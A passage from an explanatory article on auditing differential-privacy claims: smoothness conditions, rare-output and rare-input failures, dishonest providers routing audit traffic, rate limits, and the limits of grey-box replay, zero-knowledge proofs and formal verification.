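Estimation becomes possible if the output probabilities change smoothly. Gorla and colleagues assume that outputs lie in an interval of width W and that the slope of their density is less than 2/W² everywhere. The density then can't reach zero, so no output is extremely rare, and a simple histogram of the outputs can estimate epsilon to any precision. For a form of Laplace noise restricted to the interval from 0 to 1, the slope must be less than 2. The steepest slope is 1.58 at epsilon = 1, which meets the condition, but it is 2.19 at epsilon = 1.25 and 4.63 at epsilon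 = 2, which do not.

The condition therefore fails for some of the mechanisms an auditor most wants to catch. A vendor who claims epsilon = 1 with this noise but delivers epsilon = 2 has also broken the smoothness assumption. An estimate that contradicts the claim shows that the vendor was wrong about either epsilon or smoothness, but one that is consistent with the claim can't be trusted, because the vendor may still have been wrong about smoothness. Gorla and colleagues suggest checking that neighbouring bars of the histogram have similar heights, which exposes large departures from smoothness but not small ones.

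### A rare outcome and a rare dataset

Suppose a service adds the correct noise in almost every run but has a one-in-a-million chance of publishing the whole input file each time. An auditor's chance of seeing this at least once in N runs is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N, so a 95% chance requires about 3 million runs. If 1,000 hospitals each use the service once a day, one hospital's file will be published about every three years on average.

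Whether a complete disclosure once in a million runs violates the claim depends on delta. A claim with delta = 0.00001 permits such disclosures ten times as often, so they don't refute it. With delta = 0 the disclosure is a clear violation, but the bound from the usual formula stays at zero after a single case, because one lucky guess could also produce one true positive. To refute epsilon = 1 with that formula, the auditor would need about 18 disclosures, which would take about 18 million runs on each file.

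If the claim covers the field that contains it, a long random code in the target's record lets the auditor know the false-positive rate without measuring it. A mechanism that never received the code has practically no chance of producing it. One appearance of the code is therefore enough to refute a claim with delta = 0, but the auditor still needs about 3 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

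More runs on the same file don't help if the fault appears only with other files. Suppose the counting service works correctly except when a file contains exactly 4,217 patients, of whom 1,308 have the condition, in which case it leaves out the noise. An auditor could run it a billion times on the file with 201 patients and never see the fault. Files with up to 10,000 patients allow about 50 million combinations of size and count to try.

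Gilbert and McMillan also consider a weaker claim that allows privacy failures on a small share of dataset pairs. If the auditor chooses the pairs in advance, detecting that the share of failing pairs exceeds the allowed level by one in a million takes at least about a million queries. They conclude that efficient verification without knowledge of the mechanism has to tolerate failures on both rare outputs and rare inputs.

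Programming errors are usually easier to find than this example suggests, because they tend to affect inputs that an experienced tester would try, such as an empty file or an extreme value. But someone who hides a back door can choose a trigger that no tester would think of.

### Dishonest providers and rate limits

A provider can deceive an auditor without relying on a rare trigger. The audit uploads two nearly identical files thousands of times, which is easy to recognise, so the provider can send those uploads to a correct version of the service while customers use a faulty one. The audit's result is then accurate only for the correct version, which no customer uses.

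The auditor can make the audit harder to recognise by submitting files through ordinary customer accounts at irregular times and by changing the background records in every run. For the counting service, the attacker subtracts the known background count from the published number, so 1,000 runs can use 1,000 different files that look unrelated, and the lower bound stays valid. A provider can still recognise the accounts or learn about the audit in some other way, and no analysis of the outputs can rule this out.

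If a provider might be dishonest, a pass is less trustworthy than a failure, because the provider can easily hide a violation but has no reason to fake one. If an audit through customer accounts finds a violation and an announced audit doesn't, the auditor should investigate whether both audits tested the same software.

Rate limits restrict honest audits as well. With 100 requests a day, the 4,000 runs in the earlier example take 40 days, during which the vendor may update the software. Three million runs would take 82 years. An auditor can save requests by training the attacker on a home-made copy of the system and using a sequential test. For the counting service with half the required noise, such a test needs fewer than 70 runs per file on average, which fits into two days. Placing many targets in the same file also helps if their effects on the output don't interfere.

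Some services keep a privacy budget for each file and stop answering queries once it is used up. This is correct, but it prevents repeated runs unless the service treats every upload as a new dataset. An auditor should ask how the service tracks the budget before planning the audit.

### What further access can prove

An auditor who can instrument the code needs far fewer runs. The grey-box tool by Cebere and colleagues runs the program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise, along with the state of the random number generator. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset, substituting the recorded outputs at those steps. Everything outside the noisy steps should be identical in both runs. Any difference means private data has reached a part of the program that should not depend on it.

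The tool also checks the inputs to each noisy step against the declared sensitivity, so it can find a fault like the doubled count in two runs. This basic method assumes that the noise functions and the accounting software are correct. If the auditor doesn't trust a noise function, the tool can run it many times on the recorded inputs, which is much easier than attacking the whole pipeline.

Cebere and colleagues designed the tool for developers who make honest mistakes. It checks only the datasets and program paths that the tester tries, so it would miss the counting service's secret trigger just as a black-box audit would. A customer also can't tell whether the provider runs the version that the developer tested.

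A zero-knowledge proof can show an outsider that a computation followed a stated algorithm, without revealing the data. If every release came with such a proof, a provider couldn't secretly use a different version of the software for customers. But as Cebere and colleagues point out, the proof doesn't show that the algorithm is private. The training code that divided by the batch size twice would have passed, because it ran exactly as written.

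Formal verification examines the program itself and can prove it satisfies the privacy definition for every dataset, including those no tester would think of. Cebere and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that few practitioners used it, mainly because it required specialised languages that were hard to combine with existing software. Libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics are a more practical compromise. They restrict programmers to combining approved building blocks, but moving an existing pipeline to them can mean rewriting much of it.

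| Method | Access needed | What it can show | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box audit | Inputs and outputs | A violation by the running service | Privacy on untested datasets, rare outcomes, versions that the auditor didn't reach |
| Grey-box record and replay | Code that the auditor can instrument | Which step leaks or uses the wrong sensitivity | Privacy on untested datasets and program paths, the version in use |
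| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof from the provider with each release | That the provider ran the stated algorithm | Whether that algorithm is private |
| Formal verification | Source code, often in a special language | Privacy for every dataset, within the proof's assumptions | Whether the assumptions hold and the provider runs the verified program |

Formal proofs often assume perfect random numbers and exact arithmetic, which real computers don't provide. A provider could supply a formal proof of the algorithm and a zero-knowledge proof for each release, and still reuse a random seed if neither proof covers the source of the randomness. A black-box auditor may be able to detect this by making the same request twice.
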